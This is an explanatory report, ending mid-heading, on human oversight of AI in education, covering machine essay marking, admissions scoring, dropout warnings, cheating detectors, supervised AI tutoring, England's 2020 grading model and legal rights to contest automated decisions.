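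The union argues that machines agree with people much less on complex work than people agree with each other, and that machines may squeeze marks towards the middle. Texas's essays don't support the first claim. They give the second some support, but mainly for difficult essays. On essays the engine had low confidence in marking, its marks were less spread out than the human marks for every question and category. On random essays, the two spreads were usually close. People mark the low-confidence essays in Texas, so pupils there mostly avoid the squeezed marks. If an authority cut so many markers that people could no longer mark these essays, its pupils would receive the squeezed marks.

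The union also objects that teachers learn what good work looks like by marking it. A union has an interest in keeping its members in paid work, but doctors who used AI in colonoscopies apparently lost skill, which is a reason to take the argument seriously. Some of the union's members are enthusiastic about AI marking because it would save time. The paper favours having the machine assist while a teacher remains responsible.

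### Why England doesn't let a machine mark alone

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, doesn't allow AI alone to decide a student's mark in the qualifications it regulates. It requires human judgement in marking and cites the risks of bias, inaccuracy and opacity. Exam boards may use AI in other parts of the process, such as checking human markers, and Ofqual encourages research into this.

The regulator published a working paper on the subject in January 2026. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson compares four types of marking system.

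| | Model using features that people chose | Neural network trained on marked answers | Language model given extra training on marked answers | Language model that only receives instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can follow how it reaches a mark | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same answer always gets the same mark | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Its builders control all the training data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
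| It may learn bias from human marks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| It may learn bias from other text | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The essay model with two parameters, length and linking words, was a tiny example of the first type. The last type, a language model, is the most tempting for England because it can start with only the mark scheme. Exam boards there rarely reuse questions or try them out beforehand, so they have no marked answers from which a machine could learn. But boards have the least control over this type. Most scripts in England are handwritten, so software would first have to transcribe them. Williamson notes that a language model used for this may "correct" a pupil's mistakes before anyone has marked them.

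An exam board might reply that none of this matters if the machine's marks agree with those of good examiners. Williamson gives several reasons why agreement isn't enough:

- **The machine may reward the wrong thing.** If pupils who write good essays also tend to write long ones, a model can match human marks closely by measuring length. It will then give too much to a long, empty essay.
- **Human marks have faults of their own.** A machine that reproduces them perfectly is no better than they are.
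- **Equal disagreement can hide unequal treatment.** Two examiners may differ because one is stricter that day. A machine may differ from both because it penalises spelling more heavily, and it will do so for every pupil who spells badly.
- **Pupils change how they write.** Once they know that a machine is marking, they may look for tricks. Williamson cites research from 2023 in which marking engines built on BERT, an early language model, were more likely than an older type of engine to overmark essays with shuffled words. Newer models may be harder to fool in this way, but pupils will try other ways.
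- **A good result on one exam may not carry over to the next.** A machine that marks a persuasive letter well may be poor at marking an analysis of a poem.

The third reason also helps explain why pupils might reject a machine that made slightly fewer errors. Williamson cites a view that people tolerate random marking error better than bias, because random error favours nobody. Public anger over England's calculated grades in 2020 suggests that exam boards should take such views seriously.

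An opaque system might also break Ofqual's legal requirement that a mark take account of all the evidence the rules allow, because it could ignore the second half of an essay without anybody knowing. A board can test for this by replacing the second half of a few hundred essays with much weaker writing, and failing the system if the marks don't fall. A fall shows that the second half affected the marks for those essays, but the board still can't be sure about every other essay.

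### What the examiner sees

In several of the arrangements that Williamson considers, a machine marks first. If a person then checks only a sample, the board must decide what to do when she finds a bad mark. Massachusetts could identify its 1,400 wrongly marked essays because a technical fault had caused the errors. But if an opaque model gives one essay a strange mark and nobody can find the cause, the board can't tell which other essays have the same problem and may have to re-mark them all.

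Having a person review every machine mark avoids this difficulty but saves no marking. It also risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. An examiner who would have given an essay a 3 may give it a 4 after seeing that the machine did. This seems likely given the experiment with students in Zurich, who were less likely to correct a model's large errors than its small ones. But an examiner has the whole essay and a mark scheme, so she may resist anchoring better than the students did.

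An exam board could fairly easily measure how much suggested marks influence its own examiners. It could give 200 of them the same 50 essays and show half the examiners a suggested mark one point too high and the other half a mark one point too low. If the two groups' average marks differed by 1 point, half of the 2-point difference in the suggestions would have passed into the marks. A third group without suggestions would show whether accurate suggestions help at all. The board would have to use old essays so that no pupil received a manipulated mark.

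If examiners anchored on the machine's marks, their agreement would also be weaker evidence that those marks are right, since they might simply be deferring to the machine. In Texas, where engineers retrain the engine on human marks, the engine could then learn to repeat its own earlier mistakes. Texas avoids this by hiding the engine's marks from its human markers.

Parallel marking solves the problem in a similar way. A person and a machine mark the same essay separately, and a senior examiner reviews it if their marks differ widely. This suits England well because only one person marks most scripts there. The machine can be very useful for finding the first examiner's mistakes even if it is no better at marking. Suppose each makes a serious error on 50 essays in 1,000, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong on only two or three essays, so the senior examiner will need to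 read about 95 essays and can correct around 47 of the first examiner's 50 errors.

Reviewing essays on which the machine and an examiner disagree helps less if both make the same mistakes. The exam board also needs to record which pupils' essays produce the disagreements. If pupils with a regional dialect appear unusually often, either the machine or the examiners may be treating them unfairly.

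Jisc, a technology organisation for British education, has run year-long pilots in which staff at 38 colleges and universities try AI tools for marking and feedback. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* reports early findings that keeping a person meaningfully involved can be hard in practice, and that parallel marking makes it easier. Participants also found that the tools worked better when teachers wrote down exactly what they expected. These are impressions without error rates, so they don't show how many bad marks people catch with or without parallel marking.

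According to the pilots, feedback during a course is the safest and most effective use of machine marking. That makes sense because a student who gets a silly comment on a draft can ask her teacher about it the next day, and nobody loses a university place because of the mistake. A teacher who corrects the comment also learns something about the tool.

### Whether the machine is better than an examiner

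None of these authorities has convincingly shown that its machine marks better than people. Texas's engine agrees with human readers about as well as they agree with each other, but this agreement can't show that its marks are closer than theirs to what the essays deserve.

A stronger test would have a panel agree on marks without seeing any earlier ones, then compare both the machine's and ordinary examiners' marks with the panel's. Williamson recommends gathering several kinds of evidence and concludes that there is no general case yet for AI marking in high-stakes exams. An exam board would have to make the case for each qualification.

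The comparison should also include the checks around each marker. English examiners train together, apply a common mark scheme and have some of their work monitored, which reduces the harm one poor examiner can do. A machine that marks better than an examiner working alone might still do worse than this arrangement, or it might do better once it has random blind checks and a referral rule of its own. Of the arrangements described here, random blind marking has the best evidence, because it continuously measures how the machine compares with people. Letting teachers see essays and marks before the results are final has exposed a real fault, but one case can't show how many faults it misses.

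Whether machine marking is worthwhile may depend on how many answers people must mark first. Suppose an exam has ten new written questions each year, and the board wants 3,000 human-marked answers to each before it trusts a machine, as many as Texas used for training. With 200,000 candidates, people would mark 30,000 of 2 million answers, or 1.5 per cent, and the machine could save a lot of work on the rest. In a subject with 2,000 candidates, people would have marked every answer before the board had enough to train the machine.

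## What oversight works for admissions, warnings, cheating checks and tutoring?

An exam authority that doubts a machine's mark can ask a person to mark the same essay. Schools and universities also use AI to help choose applicants, predict who will drop out, look for cheating and tutor pupils, and mistakes in these jobs are often harder to check. Some of these mistakes show up much sooner than others. A pupil who gets a confusing hint in maths may get the next question wrong a minute later, but a university that turns away a good applicant will probably never find out.

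### A model as the second reader of application essays

Virginia Tech, a US public university, asks applicants for four short essays of up to 120 words each. Two people used to score every essay from 1 to 12, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Virginia Tech (2025) announced that an AI model would replace one of the two readers, starting with that year's applications. A second person now reads the essay if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), the model only confirms the human reader's score, and admissions staff make all the decisions.

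The lower threshold makes the check stricter, but by less than it seems to. Suppose one reader's scores vary around an essay's average score with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the model always gives the average. The gap between two readers' scores then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, while the gap between a reader's score and the model's has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the old rule sent about 11 per cent of essays to another person and the new rule sends about 21 per cent. The new threshold would have sent 38 per cent with two human readers.

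Juan Espinoza, who runs admissions, told Gecker (2025) that the saving was "at least 8,000 hours" a year (*After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*). Readers take about two minutes per essay, so removing one reader from the previous year's 230,000 or so essays would save about 7,700 hours. The extra referrals in the example would reduce this to about 6,900. The university saves less money than these hours suggest, because the second readers were 200 to 300 volunteers from its own staff (College Admissions News, *Humans And AI Collaborate To Review College Admission Essays*). Applicants benefit more directly, because the university expected to send decisions in late January instead of late February or early March.

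The quality of the scores is less clear. Espinoza says research showed the model was as effective as a real person, but the university's announcements don't include an error rate or the number of essays that go to a second person. The first class admitted this way had 7,495 students, from 58,052 applications, and Virginia Tech says it met its goals. The process can therefore fill the places, but these results don't show whether it chose the right people.

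Agreement with human readers wouldn't show this either, although *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found it to be generally moderate to good across 65 studies. A better test is whether the scores help to predict what happens to students later. *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, an earlier study co-written by the leader of Virginia Tech's research team, trained models to find qualities such as leadership in 3,131 application essays, and found that the models' scores helped to predict who would graduate. Virginia Tech could run the same test on its new tool in a few years, though only for the applicants it admitted.

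In the meantime, the human reader should score each essay without seeing the model's score, as Texas's markers do. A panel could re-read a random sample of essays on which the reader and model agreed, and compare the results for different groups of applicants. Espinoza says that grades and course difficulty matter most in admissions, so mistakes in essay scores will change fewer decisions than mistakes in an exam mark.

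### When applicants start using AI too

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used AI to rate the grammar and style of application essays. Applicants and parents complained after the student newspaper reported this in January 2025. The university later dropped the ratings because so many applicants were writing with AI that the ratings had become less useful, according to CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026).

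Comparing a model with a human reader won't catch this form of drift. The model may have rated the writing as accurately as ever, but good writing had become weaker evidence about the applicant, and a human reader would probably have given the same essays high marks. Somebody has to check from time to time whether the essay still measures what the university wants to know. Tulane University dropped one of its essays partly because of concerns about AI.

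The California Institute of Technology uses AI to gather new evidence about applicants. Those who submit a research project answer a chatbot's questions about it on video, and professors watch the recording. They can judge from the answers whether the applicant understands the project, without relying on a score.

Summaries are harder to oversee. At Syracuse University, AI reviews each transcript first and drafts a short summary for the admissions staff, who make every decision, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*. Stony Brook University is testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters that could point out, for example, that an applicant's parent had died. If the summary leaves out the death, a reader who relies on it won't know anything is missing. A university could have other staff read a few hundred complete files without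 summaries and see how often they reach a different decision.

### Wisconsin's warnings about dropping out

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that predicted which pupils in grades 6 to 9, roughly ages 11 to 15, would fail to graduate from high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil. Twice a year, schools received a list that marked each pupil green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

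Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, used nearly a decade of data to test whether the predictions were accurate and whether they helped. To test whether they helped, the researchers compared pupils close to the cut-off between two colours, because red pupils as a group were more likely than green ones to drop out anyway.

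Suppose the system marks a pupil red if her predicted chance of graduating on time is below 80 per cent. A pupil at 79.5 per cent and another at 80.5 per cent are almost alike, but only the first gets a red label. If the label leads teachers to give useful help, pupils just below the cut-off should graduate more often than the general trend predicts. This method measures the label's effect on pupils near the cut-off, so it can't show whether the lists helped in other ways, such as by persuading a district to hire more counsellors.

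The system sorted pupils accurately by risk. The labels may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Someone who checked only the predictions would have judged the system a success, even if it had changed nothing for the pupils.

One likely reason is that nobody had decided what schools should do about pupils marked red. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no instructions for acting on the scores and kept no systematic record of the help pupils received. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether schools did nothing, gave help that didn't work, or were already helping the same pupils before the list arrived.

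Better predictions wouldn't necessarily have made much difference. Suppose a school has 100 pupils rated red, 25 of whom would fail to graduate without help, and its support programme helps one in five of those 25 graduate, which adds 5 graduates. A more accurate list that included 30 such pupils would raise this to 6, while a programme that helped two in five would raise it to 10 with the old list.

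The prediction may not need to be about individual pupils. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that in a state as segregated as Wisconsin, data on whole schools or districts predict dropping out just as reliably. The state could then give more money to schools where many pupils drop out, without putting a colour beside any child's name. A former pupil told The Markup that the high-risk label meant not giving children a chance. However, a school with a counsellor still has to choose which pupils she sees, and a figure for the whole school can't help with that.

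Warnings can work when staff have a plan for acting on them. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites a 2017 experiment in 73 American high schools, in which early-warning systems reduced chronic absence and course failure. Staff using the systems also had a procedure for choosing help for each pupil and following it up. After a year, 10 per cent of pupils in the schools with the system were chronically absent, compared with 14 per cent in the other schools. The experiment tested the warnings and the procedure together, so it can't show how much the warnings contributed.

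A pupil flagged in grade 6 won't graduate for about six years, so schools need an earlier way to tell whether a warning system works. They can record what help each flagged pupil gets and check her attendance a month or two later. If a counsellor has time for only half of the flagged pupils, the school can choose at random among those with similar scores, then compare the two groups to learn whether the help works. This doesn't reduce the number of pupils who get help.

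### Why a good cheating detector accuses honest students

An AI detector estimates the probability that a machine wrote a text. Suppose students hand in 2,000 essays, and 5 per cent of them are dishonest. The detector flags 80 per cent of the dishonest essays and 2 per cent of the honest ones.

| | Essays | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Honest | 1,900 | 38 | 1,862 |
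| All | 2,000 | 118 | 1,882 |

The detector is right about 98 per cent of the honest essays, but 38 of the 118 flagged essays, or 32 per cent, are honest, because honest essays far outnumber dishonest ones. A flag multiplies the odds that an essay is dishonest by 80 ÷ 2 = 40. The odds start at 1 to 19, so they rise to 40 to 19, or about two to one. In a class where only 1 per cent of essays were dishonest, about 71 per cent of flagged essays would be honest.

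As with the exam marks, the errors may fall mostly on one group. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61 per cent of these essays as machine-written, although they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have since improved. When Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared four detectors in 2025, the best commercial one flagged almost no medium-length or longer human writing, while an older free model flagged a large share of it.

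A detector that wrongly flagged only 1 honest essay in 1,000 would lead to about 2 false accusations among the 1,900 honest essays instead of 38. A university would still need evidence that this rate held for its own students, including those who use grammar software or write in a second language. Even a perfect detector would show only that a machine wrote the text, and whether that is cheating depends on the rules of the course.

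The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged cheating in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. The university called these figures substantially overstated, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating them. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. While she was looking for her first job, her transcript listed her results as withheld. Staff asked some students for their notes and internet search histories to prove they had done their own work. The university stopped using its Turnitin detector in March 2025.

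The share of cases dismissed, a quarter, isn't the detector's error rate. Some referrals had other causes, the university may have dismissed cases against some guilty students for lack of evidence, and some innocent students may have failed to prove their innocence. Nobody can calculate the error rate from these cases because no later event reveals who wrote each essay.

A lecturer who gets a plagiarism report can open the original source and compare the passages. An AI detector usually gives her only a percentage, perhaps with some sentences highlighted, which she can't check. Her approval of an accusation therefore adds very little unless she gathers her own evidence, for example by looking at earlier drafts or asking the student to explain the argument and why they chose a particular source.

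Suppose the lecturer talks to each flagged student for half an hour and concludes that 80 per cent of the dishonest students and 10 per cent of the honest ones cheated. The 118 conversations would take 59 hours and lead to 64 correct findings and about 4 wrong ones. These rates are invented, and a nervous student might do badly, so students would still need to be able to appeal. The lecturer could also talk to a few randomly chosen students whose essays weren't flagged. This would give her some idea of how many dishonest essays the detector misses, and students would have less reason to take an invitation as an accusation.

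A course can avoid much of this work if students write some of their assessed essays under supervision. This doesn't suit every kind of essay, but it makes the result depend less on catching cheats afterwards.

### Tutors who approved every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the online maths platform Eedi, reports a trial with much closer supervision. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training in teaching. The trial ran for seven weeks in five British secondary schools, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15.

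The platform helped pupils when they got the first question of a unit wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a pre-written hint and the other 74 to chat with a tutor. They also randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. In the supervised chats, LearnLM drafted each message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

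The tutors sent 74.4 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages unchanged, or 76.4 per cent counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, often an emoji. The most common reason for an edit, in 44.3 per cent of cases, was that LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain their thinking after they had understood the problem and wanted to move on. Another 19.5 per cent of edits changed the tone, for example to greet a pupil the tutor had helped before. In these cases the tutors improved the messages by using what they knew about the pupil, much as the child-welfare workers used what they had heard on the phone.

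The researchers found no harmful messages and only five factual errors, about one in every 720 drafts. But tutors found these errors by reviewing the messages they had edited or rewritten. This review would have missed any mistakes in drafts they had approved, so the true number may be higher.

| | Hint written in advance | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the same question on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
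| Solved at least one later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Solved the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most because it measures whether pupils could use what they had learned on a new topic. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors there was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so it may have had no advantage. The evidence that supervised LearnLM did better than the written hints is much stronger. The makers of the model and the platform ran the trial, and LearnLM had unusually good information. For each question, the platform supplied the misunderstanding that had probably led to the pupil's wrong answer, which is more definite information than a tutor could get from a history essay.

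Every chat in the trial had a qualified teacher in it, so the results don't show how LearnLM would do alone. They also don't show how many pupils one tutor can supervise. Most tutors said the most useful feature was being able to support several pupils at once. But tutors switched between the two kinds of chat during the same lesson, and the researchers couldn't properly measure the time saved.

### Whether approval can last

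If there is only one factual error in 720 messages, a tutor looking only for errors would soon stop reading carefully. In the trial, tutors changed about a quarter of the messages, mostly for other reasons, which probably helped them stay alert. If a later version of LearnLM learns when to let a pupil move on, tutors will have less to change and may be more likely to miss the rare mistake. Having tutors approve every message could become a weaker safeguard as the model improves, even if the school can still pay for it.

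A school could start by having someone approve every message, as in the trial, and then let the model send messages directly. The model would call a tutor when a pupil asked for one, got the same question wrong twice, or seemed upset. Teachers would also read a random sample of messages. They would need to read about 2,200 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error that affects 1 message in 720.

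The platform can also track what pupils do next. If pupils who get a certain explanation often fail the following question, a teacher can review the explanation the same day. Any harm is usually small and easy to repair, since the teacher can explain the topic again in the next lesson.

But some harm doesn't show in any single message. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of them an ordinary chatbot for maths practice. These pupils did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils without it, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that everyone took without help. A second version, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, largely avoided the damage. A tutor checking each of the ordinary chatbot's answers might have found nothing wrong. Schools should therefore test pupils regularly without the AI,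 and they can use their existing tests to do this.

### What a school can afford

If each of a school's 1,000 pupils has two AI tutoring chats a week for 38 weeks, and the model sends eight messages per chat, the school has 608,000 messages a year to supervise. The table compares the staff time this would take with the time for other checks. It assumes the school also has the 2,000 essays from the cheating example and 50 pupils on a dropout list.

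| Task | Time for each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every tutoring message | 15 seconds | 2,533 |
| Check a random 2,200 tutoring messages | 1 minute | 37 |
| Talk to the writers of 118 flagged essays | 30 minutes | 59 |
| Discuss 50 pupils at risk of dropping out, once a term | 20 minutes | 50 |
| Give those 50 pupils individual support | 30 minutes a week | 950 |

Approving every message would take about as many hours as two full-time teachers in England can be required to work in a year. The three quicker checks together take 146 hours, or about four hours a week. The school would do better to spend the remaining time on supporting the 50 pupils, because a dropout warning is useless unless someone has time to act on it. If it can support only 20 pupils, it should ask for a list of about 20.

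A school can supervise tutoring lightly because it can notice and fix most mistakes quickly. It can't do so as easily when a student is wrongly found to have cheated or refused a university place, so a person should look at the evidence before such a decision takes effect and have enough time to disagree with the machine's result. This review is slower, but there are far fewer of these decisions than tutoring messages.

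Even this may be expensive for universities with many applicants, though the cost per application can be low. The University of Michigan spends $500,000 a year on 125 to 150 part-time readers who help with application essays, according to Higher Ed Dive's *3 admissions experts on why they require — or nixed — supplemental essays*. It received over 115,000 applications for 2026, so the readers cost about $4 per application.

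## What can the person affected demand, and who is responsible?

A university that wrongly rejects an applicant will rarely notice on its own, but the applicant knows more about her case and has good reason to look for the mistake. Contestation means challenging the decision with a real chance of changing it.

Suppose a college uses a model to award bursaries. It refuses one to a student because its records show her family's income from before her father lost his job. To get this put right, she needs six things:

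1. Notice: the college tells her that it has refused the bursary and that a model took part in the decision.
2. Reasons: it tells her that family income counted most against her.
3. Access to the data: it shows her the income figure, so she can see that it is out of date.
4. A reviewer who can depart from the result: somebody with the power to grant the bursary reads her father's dismissal letter.
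5. A remedy: the college pays her before she has to give up her place.
6. Correction of similar cases: the college looks for other applicants with old income figures.

The college could tell her about the decision, fully explain its reasons and give her all the data, and she could still go without the money because nobody has the power to change the result. Something similar happened to exam pupils in England in 2020.

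### England's exam grades in 2020

England cancelled its school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. For each subject, schools sent the exam boards the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got, and a ranking of the pupils. In a privacy statement, the exam regulator Ofqual (2020) explained how a statistical model would set the final grades. For A levels, which decide most university places, the model took the school's past results in the subject, usually from 2017 to 2019. It adjusted them if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. This gave the school a set number of As, Bs and so on, which the pupils received in order of rank.

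Suppose a school has 20 history pupils and the model allocates it 2 As, 6 Bs, 8 Cs and 4 Ds. The pupil ranked third gets a B, even if her teachers gave her an A. Ofqual pointed out that the model used no artificial intelligence. The pupil could check the last step, which matches ranks to grades, by hand.

Ofqual was fairly open about its exam results model. It had consulted on the method and published a factsheet and a video, but it planned to release the final details only on results day. The Royal Statistical Society complained about a lack of transparency, according to Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models*.

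The third-ranked pupil could dispute very little, even knowing the method. Ofqual's *Student guide to appeals and malpractice or maladministration complaints* (2020) told pupils that only their school could appeal, for example if the exam board had used the wrong data or the school's past results were a poor guide to this year's. Nobody could appeal against the teachers' grade or ranking. Ofqual argued that no one was better placed than the teachers to judge how a pupil would have done. Moving one pupil up the ranking would also push down another, who would then need her own appeal.

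Ofqual's 2020 grading model was especially likely to give too low a grade to a very able pupil at a school with weak past results. But Ofqual said that such errors would mostly be visible only in data for the whole school (FE Week, *Exams 2020 Ofqual confirms final appeals process for GCSEs and A levels*, 2020), and the pupil didn't have that data. She could sit an exam in the autumn, but three days before results day, Cuthbert's *A-Levels 2020* (2020) warned that this would probably mean starting university a year late.

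Ofqual knew about this problem beforehand. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Roger Taylor estimated that about 0.2 per cent of grades were affected. He said nobody could tell in advance which grades to change, so Ofqual relied on appeals to correct them.

The complaints went far beyond that group. Just before results day, the Guardian reported that nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades submitted by teachers would go down, according to HEPI's *The exams catastrophe* (2020). In the Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020), Taylor later gave MPs an example that helps explain the anger. If 1,000 pupils each had an 80 per cent chance of an A, about 200 of them would do badly on the day in a normal year and get a B, so the system gave 200 of them a B.

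This gets the total right, but it can make more of the individual grades wrong. If the rankings are no better than chance, 160 of the 200 pupils given a B would have got an A in the exam, and 160 of the 800 given an A would have got a B. That makes 320 wrong grades, whereas giving everyone an A would have produced only 200, all of them too high. More accurate rankings would reduce the 320, and Ofqual expected teachers to rank pupils better than they graded them. But a check on national totals would have found nothing wrong whether or not the rankings were accurate. Taylor wrote that the approach lost public confidence even where it worked exactly as Ofqual had intended.

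The government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades on 17 August, four days after A-level results day. Each pupil received the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. In *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, the education secretary said there was more unfairness than an appeals process could reasonably resolve. The remedy reached every pupil whose grade was too low, including those who hadn't complained. It also left many grades too high, so universities had to find extra places, and applicants the following year had to compete with people who held those grades.

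Publishing the method therefore gave pupils no control over their grades, though it let critics predict the trouble. HEPI notes that a comment on a report in June had estimated that about 37 per cent of grades in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, might go down. But the critics couldn't change the model, and the pupils had no reviewer who could look at their work.

### What the law entitles people to

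Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let her bring in a human, give her point of view and contest the decision.

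Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation may avoid the duty to offer human review by adding a person to the process. Ofqual argued in 2020 that the grades weren't solely automated, because teachers had ranked the pupils and exam board staff would sign off the results. By that argument, pupils had no right to human review of their grades. They also couldn't challenge the teachers' rankings.

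Computer Weekly reported that the data protection regulator repeated Ofqual's position and told pupils to take their concerns to the exam boards first. The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggested in *Potential data protection challenges to A level results* that pupils might still be able to ask Ofqual for a new decision. They would have had to show that the grades were solely automated, and the withdrawal made the question less urgent.

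In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore still applies when a bank clerk approves whatever the score suggests. Without this ruling, the bank could have told a rejected customer that it couldn't explain the score, while the agency said it hadn't decided anything.

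In February 2025, the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. Such an explanation is close to the counterfactuals described earlier, so even an opaque system can meet the standard fairly well. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to show it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

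UK courts don't have to follow either judgment, because both came after Brexit took full effect. The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules permit more such decisions than EU law does, except those that use sensitive data such as health records. But organisations must tell people about these decisions, hear their side, and let them have a human intervene and contest the result. Whether the 2020 grades would count as solely automated under this test is debatable. Teachers did real work on every pupil, but they did it before the model assigned any grades, and the exam boards' later checks didn't include reading her essays.

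The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the design of the system. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In education, four uses are high-risk:

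- deciding who gets into a school, college or course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating what people have learned, including when the result steers their further learning
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can get access to
- monitoring pupils for forbidden behaviour during tests

A system that marks essays and a model that scores university applicants clearly belong on this list. A tutoring system may also belong if it tests pupils and adjusts their lessons. The list doesn't mention dropout warnings, and a detector that checks essays written at home may not count as monitoring a test.

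These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act also lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output and that decision seriously affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This applies even if a human made the final decision, so it avoids the problem with "solely".

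University students in England and Wales face a different obstacle, because the ombudsman for student complaints can't reconsider academic judgement, such as whether an essay deserved a higher mark. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that this rule protects a university only if an expert really formed a view of the work. Whether a lecturer or a machine decided the mark is a question of fact, which the ombudsman can examine. In one earlier case, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the ombudsman found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over a detection tool. If a university officially has AI propose marks, its lecturers will need to show more than a signature, such as notes they made before seeing the AI's mark.

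### When the reviewer takes the blame

A legal duty to involve a person can protect the institution more than the people affected by its decisions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of individual decisions. He argues that reviewers mostly can't do what is expected of them, which fits most of the experiments described earlier. The requirement therefore makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and managers and suppliers can blame the reviewer when the system does harm.

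In one of Green's examples, from 2016, Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult COMPAS, the reoffending score, in sentencing. The court said that the score must not determine the sentence, and it upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it can change some sentences, so the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do that, instead of relying on judges to be careful.

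The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has similar concerns. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve assumptions that organisations often make and shouldn't:

- About the system, they assume that it will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will pass unusual cases to a person.
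- About people and systems working together, they assume that the output doesn't influence the reviewer, that a decision isn't automated if somebody supervises it, and that the two do better together than apart. They also assume that the reviewer has the authority to decide and the tools to override, that explanations improve oversight, and that a reviewer can make up for a poor system.
- About the reviewer, they assume that she knows what to do, is able to do it, and has the right intentions.

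The reviewer's authority to change a decision matters most to the person who complains. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each with a different level of help. Advisers could officially change someone's group, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money back from welfare recipients. Staff were supposed to check the automated debt notices, but they had targets for how many to issue, which gave them a reason not to help recipients who complained.

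Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. The agency would first show in writing that the decision suits an algorithm and that the algorithm is accurate and fair. If it plans to have people review the decisions, it would also need evidence that they can do so. Researchers could start with quick experiments on members of the public, then test the staff who will do the job, and the agency would keep monitoring the staff after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council has discussed it in public and agreed.

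The first half of this proposal is sensible. The Polish job centres, for example, could have discovered within weeks that their advisers hardly ever changed a person's group. The second half is less reliable, because people may approve a plan without realising what it will do to them. When Ofqual consulted on its aims for standardising grades in 2020, 89 per cent of respondents agreed, and Taylor says all the teaching unions supported the approach. He concluded that people easily accept a policy as fair overall until it affects them individually. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing invented but realistic cases alongside its plan. If Ofqual had published the case of a straight-A pupil who drops to a B because her school rarely gets As, the argument would have started in April instead of August.

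### Who is responsible when a person and a machine decide together

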